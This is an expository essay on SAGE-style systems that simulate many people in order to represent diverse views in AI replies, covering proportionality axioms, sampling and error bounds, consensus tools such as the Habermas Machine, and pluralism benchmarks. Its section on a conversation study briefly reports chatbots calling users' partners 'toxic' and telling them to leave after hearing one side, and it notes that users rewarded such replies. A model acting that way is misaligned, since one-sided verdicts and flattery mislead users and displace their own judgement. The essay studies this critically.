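The axiom doesn't require this outcome, since a slate with two answers from (0, 0) and one from (1, 0) also satisfies mPJR+. The dissenter at (0, 1) is no worse off, because the nearest answer is still at (0, 0). Including only one of the two dissenters would be arbitrary, but a coin toss could decide which, and either seems better than a duplicate. The fault is therefore in SEAR, and a system could try to fix it by swapping near-duplicates for missing views, as long as the slate still passed the test for mPJR+.

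The problem could easily occur with a real pool. Suppose 70 per cent of a pool favours conscription, and the other 30 per cent is split into five camps of 6 per cent, such as pacifists, carers and people who object to the cost. Each camp is too small to fill a place on a slate of ten alone. If each camp is closer to a lukewarm supporter of conscription than to the other camps, the three places they can fill together may all go to lukewarm supporters, and the reply will contain no opponents.

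Another solution is to state how common each view is instead of showing it through places on the slate. The router already estimates where everyone in the pool stands when it chooses a slate, so the reply could include one answer from each location and the number of people there. In the example, the counts would be four, one and one, and the k-means slate would become the more informative one. The counts would be only as good as the router's estimates, but the same is true of a slate chosen by SEAR.

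### How large the pool has to be

The second mathematical result concerns the step from the pool to the population. If the people in the pool are a random sample, some groups will be smaller in the pool than in the population. Kraiczy and colleagues allow for this with a margin ε. A group has a guaranteed claim to ℓ places if it makes up at least ℓ/k + ε of the population. The required pool size is

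n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

where N is the size of the population and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples. It implies that the probability of a given group falling short in the sample by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The proof needs this to hold for only kN groups, because for each person and each possible number of places, it is enough to check the people whose views are closest to that person's. Multiplying the two gives a total failure probability of at most 2kNe^(−2nε²), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

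For the whole world, with N = 8 billion, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the logarithm is 28.8 and the formula gives about 16,000 people. Kraiczy and colleagues state a figure of roughly 9,000 for the same values, but that corresponds to ε = 0.04. The error doesn't affect their main point that the pool can be tiny compared with the population. A tenfold increase in the population adds only about 1,300 people to the pool, whereas doubling the precision (halving ε) quadruples it.

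The guarantee is weaker for a pool of the size Kraiczy and colleagues treat as typical. With 1,000 simulated people and a country of 50 million adults, ε is about 0.11. A group then needs about 21 per cent of the population to be sure of one of ten places, more than twice the proportional 10 per cent. This is a worst-case figure, and smaller groups will often get a place.

Three further conditions limit the result. First, its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. A single pool serves every prompt, so with δ = 0.05 the guarantee could fail for as many as one prompt in 20. For the guarantee to hold at once for a million prompts specified in advance, the pool would need roughly 7,700 more people.

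Sampling also loosens the standard for representation. Kraiczy and colleagues measure disagreement as an angle. If every member of a group is within an angle β of an omitted answer, their theorem guarantees the group only answers within 4β. That is 40 degrees when β is 10 degrees, and the theorem guarantees nothing when β is 45 degrees or more.

The theorem also assumes that every simulated person in the pool answers exactly as the real person would. It is about sampling people, so it would apply equally to a panel of 16,000 real people.

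Kraiczy and colleagues extend the result to stratified samples, which need a somewhat larger pool. They also prove a version in which the pool size doesn't depend on the population size. It grows with the number of embedding dimensions instead, so this version helps only when there are few dimensions. With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.03, the main term in the pool size alone is about 390,000.

### How errors add up

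The remaining results concern inexact simulations. Here, a person's preference and an answer are both represented as arrows of length 1, and the person's reward from the answer is the cosine of the angle between them. An ideal answer has a reward of 1, an answer at a right angle has 0, and an answer pointing the opposite way has −1. This is a strong assumption about how people judge text, and existing viewpoint embeddings predict people's preferences only moderately well.

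Kraiczy and colleagues prove that, if the simulations are exact, the system ends up with the same ten answers whether it queries all 1,000 simulated people and then picks ten answers, or picks ten people by their known preferences and queries only those. In practice nobody knows the people's preferences, so the system has to rely on its low-compute predictor of the simulated answers.

This leaves two sources of error. The fidelity gap α is the largest angle between any person's true preference and the answer of their simulation. The prediction error η (eta) is the largest angle between any simulation's actual answer and the predicted one. A group whose members are all within β of an omitted answer is then guaranteed its share of answers within an angle of

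β + 2α + 4η

of at least one member. The multiples come from adding up errors in both directions. The router compares the predicted position of a group member with the predicted position of the omitted answer. These can be β + α + 2η apart, because each prediction may be wrong by η and the member's simulation may be wrong by α. The axiom guarantees answers whose predicted positions are at most that far from a member's predicted position. Getting back from these predictions to the member's real preference and the answer's real text adds another α + 2η.

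The table shows how the guarantee for a group depends on the information the router has, when β is 10 degrees, α is 15 and η is 5.

| What the router knows | Largest angle | In the example | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers from everyone | β | 10° | 0.98 |
| Real preferences, but simulations are imperfect | α + β + the smaller of α and β | 35° | 0.82 |
| Every simulated answer | β + 2α | 40° | 0.77 |
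| Only predictions of the simulated answers | β + 2α + 4η | 60° | 0.50 |

The last row is the realistic one, and its seemingly small errors halve the guaranteed reward. The table also leaves out the sampling step, for which Kraiczy and colleagues prove a separate result. Combining the two proofs gives 4β + 3α + 4η, which is 105 degrees in this example. The guaranteed reward for the real population would then be negative, so the guarantee would be worthless.

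These bounds describe the worst case, in which every error points in the most harmful direction. Actual slates should usually do much better. But the bound is hard to use even as a rough guide, because α is a maximum over everyone in the pool. If 999 simulations are perfect and one gives the opposite of its person's view, α is 180 degrees and the theorem guarantees nothing for any group. With the other values as above, the theorem guarantees a reward above zero only if all 1,000 simulations are within 30 degrees of the people they simulate on that prompt, which the studies of individuals give little reason to expect.

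A theorem that tolerated a few bad simulations would be more useful. Its guarantee to each group might be slightly weaker in return for ignoring the worst 2 per cent of the pool. Kraiczy and colleagues raise the related question, for future work, of how to route when simulations of some subgroups are systematically less accurate than others.

### The routing experiment

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on their simulated Remesh participants and Reddit users. For the 310 Remesh participants, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 1,000 new prompts, 100 on each of ten topics related to the campus protests, such as free speech, policing and divestment. The Reddit data has 992 posts and 4,567 users, and HumanLM simulated the users.

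Kraiczy and colleagues made the predictor by further training a copy of the embedding model. It learned to take a prompt and a summary of one person and output the position of that person's simulated answer. For Remesh, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these summaries from the same simulations' answers to the training prompts. The predictor therefore had a summary of each simulated person's views on every topic in the test. It would probably make larger errors on a prompt about an unrelated topic, such as inheritance.

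Kraiczy and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the slate. The first queried every simulation and ran SEAR on the actual answers, which satisfies mPJR+ by construction. The other three queried only the simulations they had chosen. One chose them by running SEAR on the predicted positions, another by running k-means on those positions, and the last at random. For each test prompt and each k from 3 to 10, the researchers checked whether the slate satisfied mPJR+.

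SEAR with predicted positions passed on a larger share of prompts than k-means or random choice, in both domains and for every k. All three methods did worse as k increased, probably because a larger slate has to represent smaller groups, for which a small prediction error matters more, according to Kraiczy and colleagues. In the Remesh pool, a group needs 104 people to claim one place on the slate when k = 3, but only 31 when k = 10.

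The test is pass or fail, so a slate that leaves one group slightly short fails just like one that ignores half the pool. The exact check that He and colleagues devised also takes a lot of computing because it has to consider every subset of the slate, of which there are 1,024 for k = 10 and more than 33 million for k = 25. For Reddit, Kraiczy and colleagues reduced the work by sampling 300 of the 4,567 users. He and colleagues also propose a much faster check that looks only at the people nearest to each omitted answer. A slate that passes it satisfies mPJR+ if the allowed distances are tripled.

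On the prompt about whether students should be allowed to set up protest camps on university property, k-means chose four opponents. SEAR chose two opponents, one supporter and one person who called it a grey area, and its slate passed. On the prompt about whether schools should encourage pupils to take part in activism and civil disobedience, SEAR's slate failed, while the random slate happened to pass. All four of SEAR's answers favoured at least peaceful activism, whereas SEAR with access to every answer also picked someone who would discourage pupils from taking part at all.

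### What the experiment takes for granted

Kraiczy and colleagues scored the slates as if each simulated answer were that person's true preference. They set the theory's α to zero because measuring it would have required real answers to the new prompts. The scores therefore measure how well a slate represents the pool of simulations, not how well it represents the real people, and a pool of 310 badly wrong simulations could have produced the same scores.

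In the Reddit data, most real commenters said that the poster was not at fault. When a commenter did blame the poster, HumanLM simulated the opposite verdict 87 per cent of the time, counting only pairs in which both the real and the simulated comment contained a clear label. At that rate, if 20 of 100 real people would blame the poster, only about three of those 20 would be simulated as doing so. A router that represents this simulated pool perfectly will still leave out most of the criticism, and the user will get the reassurance that a sycophantic model would have given directly.

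It also makes the Reddit scores hard to interpret. One post came from a woman who had screamed at her fiancé after he returned her wedding dress and replaced it with one his mother chose. The four methods selected only answers that took her side, though one answer confusingly began by calling her the asshole. SEAR's slate passed and the k-means slate failed, but a reader would learn much the same from either. Kraiczy and colleagues acknowledge that differences between viewpoints mean less when the judgements vary so little.

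### The pension-fund example and the size of the slate

The axiom's effect is clearest in a prompt about pension funds, which asked whether the law should let fund managers consider ethical or political factors even if that might slightly reduce returns. About 80 per cent of the simulated participants were on the yes side. The slate had four places, so a group needed 25 per cent of the pool to be entitled to one, and the opponents fell short.

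SEAR picked four supporters, all of whom said that managers should be allowed to do this as long as the fund's finances did not suffer. Three of them used almost the same sentence. This slate satisfies mPJR+. The k-means slate, with three supporters and one opponent, fails, and so does the random slate, with two of each.

Three supporters out of four are too few for a camp of 80 per cent because the axiom is based on the distances between answers rather than which side they take. Many of the supporters' answers lie very close together, and the axiom requires several of the chosen answers to be equally close to this dense group. A supporter who gives a different reason may be too far away to count. Some answers may also be close because they share wording, an effect that viewpoint embeddings reduce but don't eliminate.

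For a user who wants to know what people think, the k-means slate is clearly better here. Its 75 to 25 split is close to the pool's 80 to 20, and it includes the opponents' argument that a manager's main duty is to earn returns for pensioners. A reply based on SEAR's slate would mention no opposition, although about 60 of the 310 simulated people disagreed.

Part of the problem is how large a group must be to earn a place. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, object that n/k, known as the Hare quota, demands very little of small slates. With a single place, for example, it protects only a group that includes everybody. They recommend the Droop quota, which requires slightly more than n/(k + 1) people. Australia, Ireland and Malta use it in national elections. A slate still has enough places under this quota, because a pool can't contain k + 1 separate groups of that size.

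| Places on the slate | Share needed under the Hare quota | Share needed under the Droop quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | just over 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | just over 25% |
| 4 | 25% | just over 20% |
| 10 | 10% | just over 9.1% |

Under the Droop quota, a group of 63 of the 310 simulated people would have a claim to one of the four places. The opponents of ethical investing, who number about 62, would be on the borderline. Casey and Elkind prove their results for elections in which voters list the candidates they approve of, not for distances between answers. But the budget argument for SEAR should still work at the lower price, because after k purchases the pool would have too little money left for another.

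A larger slate gives smaller minorities a claim to a place. If its members agree closely enough, a fifth of the pool has a claim to one place on a slate of five and to two places on a slate of ten. But in the experiment, slates chosen from predictions satisfied the axiom less often as the slate size k increased, so a larger slate is also less likely to meet every claim.

The system can choose a different k for each prompt, because the router predicts everyone's position before it queries anyone. If it predicts that a fifth of the pool will disagree with the rest, the system could increase k until that group is entitled to a place. It could keep k small for questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

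## Experiments on combining many views into one answer

Whatever the size of the slate, a model has to turn the selected answers into one reply. Kraiczy and colleagues don't study this step, so the evidence has to come from other systems that merge people's views. Several of these systems are designed to find a text that everyone can accept. SAGE is meant to show how people differ, so a method that works well in those systems may work badly in SAGE.

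### Three replies from the same ten answers

Suppose the slate for the question about military service contains ten invented answers. Six simulated residents favour service. Three of them think the armed forces are short of people, two like the idea of young people from different backgrounds serving together, and one would accept service only with a civilian alternative. The other four oppose it. Two object that they would lose a year of study or wages, one believes the state has no right to compel anybody, and one looks after his disabled father. The pool also contains some pacifists, but at 4 per cent they are too few to be entitled to a place on the slate.

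The model could blend these answers:

> Most people think national service is worthwhile if it is fair. They want well-staffed armed forces and like the idea of young people from different backgrounds serving together, though some would want exemptions for people with other commitments.

It could give only positions and numbers:

> Six of ten simulated residents favour mandatory service, and four oppose it.

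Or it could list the reasons without numbers, and add the pacifists:

> Supporters say that the armed forces need people, that service brings together young people from different backgrounds, and that a civilian alternative would make it acceptable. Opponents say that young people lose a year of study or wages, that the state has no right to force anyone to serve, and that some families can't spare a carer, while pacifists reject all armies.

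The blended reply sounds balanced, but it misrepresents four opponents as supporters who want exemptions. The reply with numbers is accurate but doesn't explain why people disagree. The list keeps the reasons, but it contains three in favour and four against, so a reader could easily conclude that most residents oppose service.

Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. A slate that gives both opinions equal space can mislead readers about how common each one is. They therefore divide the space in proportion to support, so the nine get nine tenths of the words. In a 100-word reply, a view held by 4 per cent of people would then get four words, which is enough to state the view ("Pacifists reject all armies") but not to give any reasons for it.

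If the reply instead states how common each view is, it can explain the reasons for each at whatever length they need. A full sentence about pacifism won't mislead anyone if it also mentions that only 4 per cent of the pool are pacifists.

### Writing a representative slate

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements, so a shared view can appear on the slate even if no participant has expressed it well. The model answers discriminative queries by predicting how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, and generative queries by writing a statement that a given number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible.

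With 100 participants and five statements, the procedure works as follows.

1. The model looks for a statement that some 20 participants would all rate highly. Ideally, it finds the one that makes the lowest of those 20 ratings as high as possible.
2. The model predicts everyone's rating of the statement, and the procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predictions.
3. Those 20 people drop out, and the procedure starts again with the other 80. It ends when each of the five statements represents 20 people.

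Fish and colleagues prove that if the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation. Suppose that at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher. The axiom then rules out assigning every one of them a statement they rate below 5. The procedure achieves this because the whole group is available until its first member drops out, so the model could have written the statement they all like. If it wrote a different one, all 20 people assigned to that statement, including the first member, must have rated it at least 5. The guarantee is fairly weak, because it covers only one member of the group for certain.

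The trial with real people concerned abortion policy. In August 2024, 100 US residents described their views at length, and GPT-4o produced a slate of five statements from their answers. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their own view, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Fish and colleagues assigned 20 of them to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 had rated their assigned statement "excellently" or "exceptionally".

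This is good evidence that five statements can cover most Americans' views on abortion, especially since the raters were not the people whose answers GPT-4o had read. But it shows only that each person liked one statement, not the whole slate. The average rating was 5.31 for assigned statements and 2.74 for all the statements in the survey. A SAGE user reads the whole synthesis, so a test of SAGE would have to ask people about all of it.

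The elaborate procedure also added little in this trial. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people rated their assigned statement "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.15. This baseline slate didn't obviously violate the axiom either. A violation requires a group of 20 people who would have been better served by a statement from the competing slate, and the largest such group had nine members, compared with five for the full procedure. Abortion may be an easy case, because Americans have argued about it in print for decades and a model's training data will already cover the main positions.

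GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a like-minded group but poor at identifying which participants could agree on one, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. A SAGE system could similarly group the ten answers by position before asking a model to write anything, which would make it harder for the model to mix opponents' views with supporters' views.

The model's predictions of ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. Its input included each person's own account of their views on abortion and their ratings of four other statements about it. A SAGE pool will rarely contain that much information about a simulated person's views on the subject of a new prompt.

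Boehmer and colleagues extend the theory to imperfect models. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and the model's new statements can fall short of the best possible rating by up to δ points. A modified procedure then gives a guarantee that is weaker by 2β + δ points. If β and δ are both 1, a group that could have agreed on a statement rated 6 is guaranteed only that one member gets a statement rated at least 3. If the model fails to find the statements with the most support, a group may also have to be larger to be guaranteed anything.

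Their system, PROSE, takes a word limit for the whole slate and chooses how many statements to write. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with 160 words per slate, and on the comments of 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE beat four simpler methods on all four datasets, but the slates were rated by GPT-4o, not by people. GPT-4o estimated how satisfied each reviewer would be, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the ones PROSE had used to build the slates. On the reviews of an obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15 out of 6, against 3.39 for PROSE. Either GPT-4o could guess what patients would write, or the scoring was too lenient to distinguish well between slates written with and without the reviews.

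OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI, helped fund the work of Fish and colleagues. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) argue that the programme's projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

### The Habermas Machine

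The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that people who debate freely and rationally will reach agreement. They tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

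Each participant writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings, which simulates an election among the drafts. The participants criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

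In the main comparison, one member of each group acted as a mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. They wrote somewhat shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

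A separate group of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which may refer to the raters' impression that its statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. For SAGE, the null result on minority views matters more than the 56 per cent, because it is the closest the study comes to testing whether merged statements preserve dissenting views.

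#### How much weight the minority got

Tessler and colleagues also measured the minority's influence with embeddings. They placed every opinion and every group statement on a line that runs from disagreement to agreement with the proposal, then calculated where the statement fell between the two camps:

statement = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their weight w in the initial statements was 0.29, proportional to their size, and it rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

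If the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42 and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. Both scores indicate moderate support, which a statement could express by including the minority's arguments or by supporting the proposal half-heartedly without mentioning them. The blended reply about military service might do quite well on this measure. The positions are also imprecise, since they correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of how much they agreed.

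Participants preferred the statements revised in response to their critiques to the initial ones in 64 to 68 per cent of cases, and an additional experiment showed that the benefit came from what people had written and not just from an extra round of effort. SAGE has no equivalent step, because the people behind the simulations never see the synthesis. A developer could have the simulated persons criticise the draft instead. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores a similar process in which language agents stand in for participants. But if a simulation gets a person's view wrong, its criticism will push the draft further in the wrong direction.

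#### Replication and criticism

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Endorsement was similarly high, and views within groups again moved closer together. The assembly is a useful check on the original samples, which came from an online recruitment platform, but the same team ran both experiments with the same system.

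The published criticism is mostly about the aim. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for agreement may work against the kind of discussion he wanted. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for.

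Tessler and colleagues already partly answer this objection by noting that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. The later paper adds that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. But the machine's training still rewards statements that people agree with, and vague statements are easy to agree with. SAGE's developers could keep the simulated election but instead ask each simulated person to rate how accurately a draft describes their view.

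Some newer training methods push models harder towards agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) have two copies of a model with opposed personas negotiate over a dilemma for up to seven turns. If the copies fail to agree, the model gets no reward. This is a sensible way to train a model to resolve conflicts, but a model trained this way may report agreement among ten answers that don't agree.

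### Consulting several communities

Other systems consult several voices without looking for a consensus. One is Modular Pluralism, the precursor to SAGE that Feng and colleagues published in 2024. Kraiczy and colleagues object that it can't adapt to every question because its set of community models is fixed. A set of religious and political communities, for example, would be little help with a question about whether a childless couple should adopt.

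*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) is a system in which the user decides how simulated people interact. The simulated people can, for instance, answer separately or respond to one another, and a moderator model summarises the result. The system can also draw nationally representative personas from government datasets. In three randomised experiments, simulated focus groups produced texts meant to appeal to a particular audience, and people chose these over a single model's direct attempt in 75 per cent of trials. Simulated discussion can therefore make a text more appealing, though this doesn't show that the discussion resembled one the audience would have had.

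Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SPICA*, steer a model towards one group at a time by putting examples of that group's preferences in its prompt. Such systems usually pick the examples most similar to the new question. SPICA also considers how much groups differ in their judgments of an example, since one that everybody judges alike provides little information about any one group. The researchers collected preferences from 544 people in four demographic groups and had 120 people evaluate the system. The improvement over picking by similarity was at most 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but every group benefited. They also found that ignoring groups works for matching the overall average, but less well for groups whose values diverge from it. SAGE's synthesis has the same problem, because a reply that satisfies the average reader may still misrepresent people who disagree with the majority.

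### Measuring what a reply leaves out

The obvious way to test a summary is to ask the people it summarises to rate it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions for such tests from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, along with 4,500 human evaluations, and used them to compare how well 18 language models summarise. Average ratings can hide a minority's low scores. If 94 per cent of people give a summary 5 out of 5 and the 6 per cent whose view it omits give it 1, the average is still 4.76.

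OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, avoids this by first grouping people by opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model answers 60 questions, and a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well represented each real participant would feel by each answer. The benchmark then averages the predictions within each opinion group. In the example above, the average would be 5 for the majority and 1 for the minority, which would reveal the omission.

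The score depends heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge assesses whether a single user would feel represented. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* also uses a modified version, in which the judge assesses whether the reply includes the user's perspective among others. The simulated resident who looks after his father might not feel represented by a reply with half a sentence about carers, but he would agree that it mentions them. For SAGE, inclusion is the fairer standard, because no reply that covers ten people can express one person's view fully. It is also easier to meet, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

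Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found a moderate negative correlation between models' coverage scores and their political neutrality, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026). This fits the example of the blended reply, which offends nobody and leaves out what the opponents think. Training a model to sound neutral may therefore make its syntheses less complete.

PluralEval, described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), checks replies against discussions among real people. It breaks the discussion into single opinions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups the reply expresses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a related study of book reviews, shows that a test of single opinions can miss how people combine them. Reviews that Gemini 2.5 wrote in the voice of different personas covered 98 per cent of the topics that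 human reviewers raised. But all the models in the study did considerably worse at covering whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that individual reviewers make.

A SAGE synthesis can lose combinations of views in the same way. The resident who objects to conscription because of his father might also believe the army needs more people. A list of reasons for and against would include both points without showing that one person can hold both. The system could preserve some of these combinations by describing one or two simulated residents' whole answers alongside the list.

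A reply can also have high coverage while including reasons nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for measuring validity as well, so that a reply has to be grounded in views that people support or consider defensible. Suppose real people give twelve reasons for or against conscription, and a reply gives ten, eight of which match theirs. Its coverage is 8/12 (67 per cent) and its validity is 8/10 (80 per cent). Adding more invented reasons would lower only its validity.

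*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* also notes that the list of twelve depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests letting the list vary with the group. That fits SAGE well, since the reference population already determines whose reasons the reply should cover. But none of these measures deals properly with softening. A judge looking for the objection to compulsion may accept "some people have concerns about freedom", even though the simulated resident said that the state has no right to compel anybody. Raters could detect the difference if they saw the resident's original answer next to the sentence that represents it and judged whether the resident would accept the wording.

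### What a reply can honestly disclose

The disclosure in a SAGE reply could be as short as "six of ten simulated residents", but readers may then treat the ten as a small poll. Even a poll of ten real people drawn at random would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and the router doesn't choose people at random. A percentage should come from the router's predictions for the whole pool.

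That percentage has two main kinds of error. If 60 per cent of a random pool of 1,000 favours service, the sampling error is about 3 points either way. Simulation error, the gap between simulated and real opinion, can be much larger. In the earlier example of 50 defence questions, the simulated percentages were 8 points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 12 points. With errors like these, real support is probably between 28 and 76 per cent (60 − 8 ± 24).

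An honest notice for this invented case might read as follows.

> **No real people answered this question.** An AI model wrote this reply from the answers of ten AI simulations. A program chose them from 1,000 simulations of adults in this country, each based on an interview with a real person in 2025. People who don't take part in surveys are missing. About 60 per cent of the simulations favour service. Because we simulated 1,000 people and not everybody, this figure could be wrong by about 3 points. The accuracy of the simulations is a larger source of uncertainty. Judging by how they compared with real answers to 50 earlier questions about defence, real support could be anywhere from 28 to 76 per cent, so we can't tell whether most people favour service. In our last check, the simulations gave five of the twelve reasons that real people gave. You can open each of the ten answers to see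 what this summary left out.

A notice that gave only the sampling error would be accurate but badly misleading, because a margin of 3 points suggests a precise poll. Advertising that the slate satisfies mPJR+ would be just as misleading, because that guarantee concerns how well ten simulations represent the other 990 simulations. If the notice says that nobody knows which side has a majority, the reply above it can't begin with "Most people think".

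Most users won't read this much small print under a chat reply, so the sentence about real people should appear in the reply itself. Developers can move whatever doesn't change between prompts into a separate document. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample document of this kind, a "Democratic System Card" for the Habermas Machine. The card describes how the machine selects a statement, and notes that success depends on the language model understanding nuanced opinions and that the machine does nothing to inform the participants. A card for SAGE could describe how the developers recruited the pool and when they last compared the simulations with real people.

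Opening the ten answers lets a user check the synthesis against the simulations, but it doesn't help the people the system simulates. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from the criticism of the Habermas Machine that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. A SAGE developer could regularly send the people in the pool a sample of the answers given in their name and let them correct the mistakes. The developer could also use these corrections, which are real answers to real prompts, to estimate the simulation error. A developer who hasn't compared simulated answers with real ones has no basis for the range in the notice, and should replace it with a statement that nobody has checked how closely the simulations match real people on this subject.

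## Whether a report of opinion helps someone who asks what to do

Even with perfectly accurate simulations and an honest notice, a SAGE reply may not answer what the user asked. Someone who types "Should I report my brother for tax fraud?" wants to know what to do, and SAGE tells her what other people would consider. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* claims that this is the better reply. Most objections to that claim aren't about accuracy, so better simulations wouldn't answer them.

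### The case for a map of views

People don't usually think that a friend who says "I'd report him" takes away anyone's freedom. The case against a model giving the same advice depends mainly on scale. Different friends give different advice, so their influence on a society partly cancels out. A model used by millions tends to give them all similar advice, so any bias in that advice influences them in the same direction.

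Suppose a million people ask a model about conscription, and 55 per cent of them would favour it without the model's advice. If the model recommends conscription and one in ten of the other 450,000 changes their mind, support rises to 59.5 per cent. One company's training choices have then moved opinion by 4.5 points, even though nobody coerced those 45,000 people and the argument that convinced them may have been good. No user could have noticed this shift from a single conversation.

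Even if the advice is sound, people who all consult the same adviser are more likely to share its blind spots. When people reach their views separately, some of them notice what the others missed.

A map of views contains no recommendation. The woman with the dishonest brother might learn from it that some people put loyalty to family first, others think of everyone who pays their taxes, and several would talk to him before going to the authorities. She still has to weigh these points herself, and a million users who read the same map can reach different conclusions. But a map can also make people think alike. If every user reads the same five considerations, a sixth may drop out of public discussion. This is a real risk when simulated people give fewer reasons than real people do.

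### How often users ask for a verdict

The argument assumes that people let a model judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to rate conversations for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt the model's value judgements in place of their own, or hand over decisions and actions that express their values.

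Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of at least one risk occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In some severe cases, users repeatedly asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do". The model had heard only one side, but it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, and the users rarely objected.

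Users also seem to like such conversations. In a separate set that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relies on these ratings would therefore have some reason to prefer verdicts to reports of opinion. Sharma and colleagues, who don't regard deference as harmful in itself, mention a more innocent explanation, that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others.

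The study measured the potential for harm. It found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement at odds with their own values, though a transcript would show this only if the user said so in the same conversation. The study's rating scale also cannot show whether SAGE would help. A conversation gets the lowest risk rating for value judgements if the model helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives without imposing one. A good SAGE reply does this by definition, so it would get the lowest rating whatever its effect on the reader.

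### Delphi, and why opinion doesn't settle the matter

If nine in ten people would report the brother, it doesn't follow that his sister should. Critics made this point in 2021 about Delphi, a model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021). A user types in an action, and Delphi replies with a moral verdict such as "It's wrong". It learned to do this from millions of moral judgements by Americans.

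Human raters judged 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers to be accurate, compared with 52.3 per cent of GPT-3's, according to an article by the cognitive scientist Jim Davies in the science magazine Nautilus. But Delphi rated telling a Christian that God does not exist as okay and telling a Muslim the same thing as wrong. It also rated a faecal transplant, which is an effective treatment for some diseases, as "disgusting", and doing something disgusting as wrong. Delphi's researchers wrote that nobody should use it for moral advice.

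*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to both the task and the results, and argues that averaging individual moral judgements leads to contradictions. The discursive dilemma, a standard example from philosophy, shows how this can happen. Three people consider whether Tom must help his neighbour move house.

| | Must people keep their promises? | Did Tom promise? | Must Tom help? |
|---|---|---|---|
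| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. Most people think that people must keep their promises, and most think that Tom promised to help, yet most also think he needn't help.

Davies points out that "accuracy" here means agreement with people's moral views, not with what is right. A more representative sample would therefore not necessarily improve the verdicts. He thinks training Delphi on the views of the whole world could plausibly make its verdicts more disturbing.

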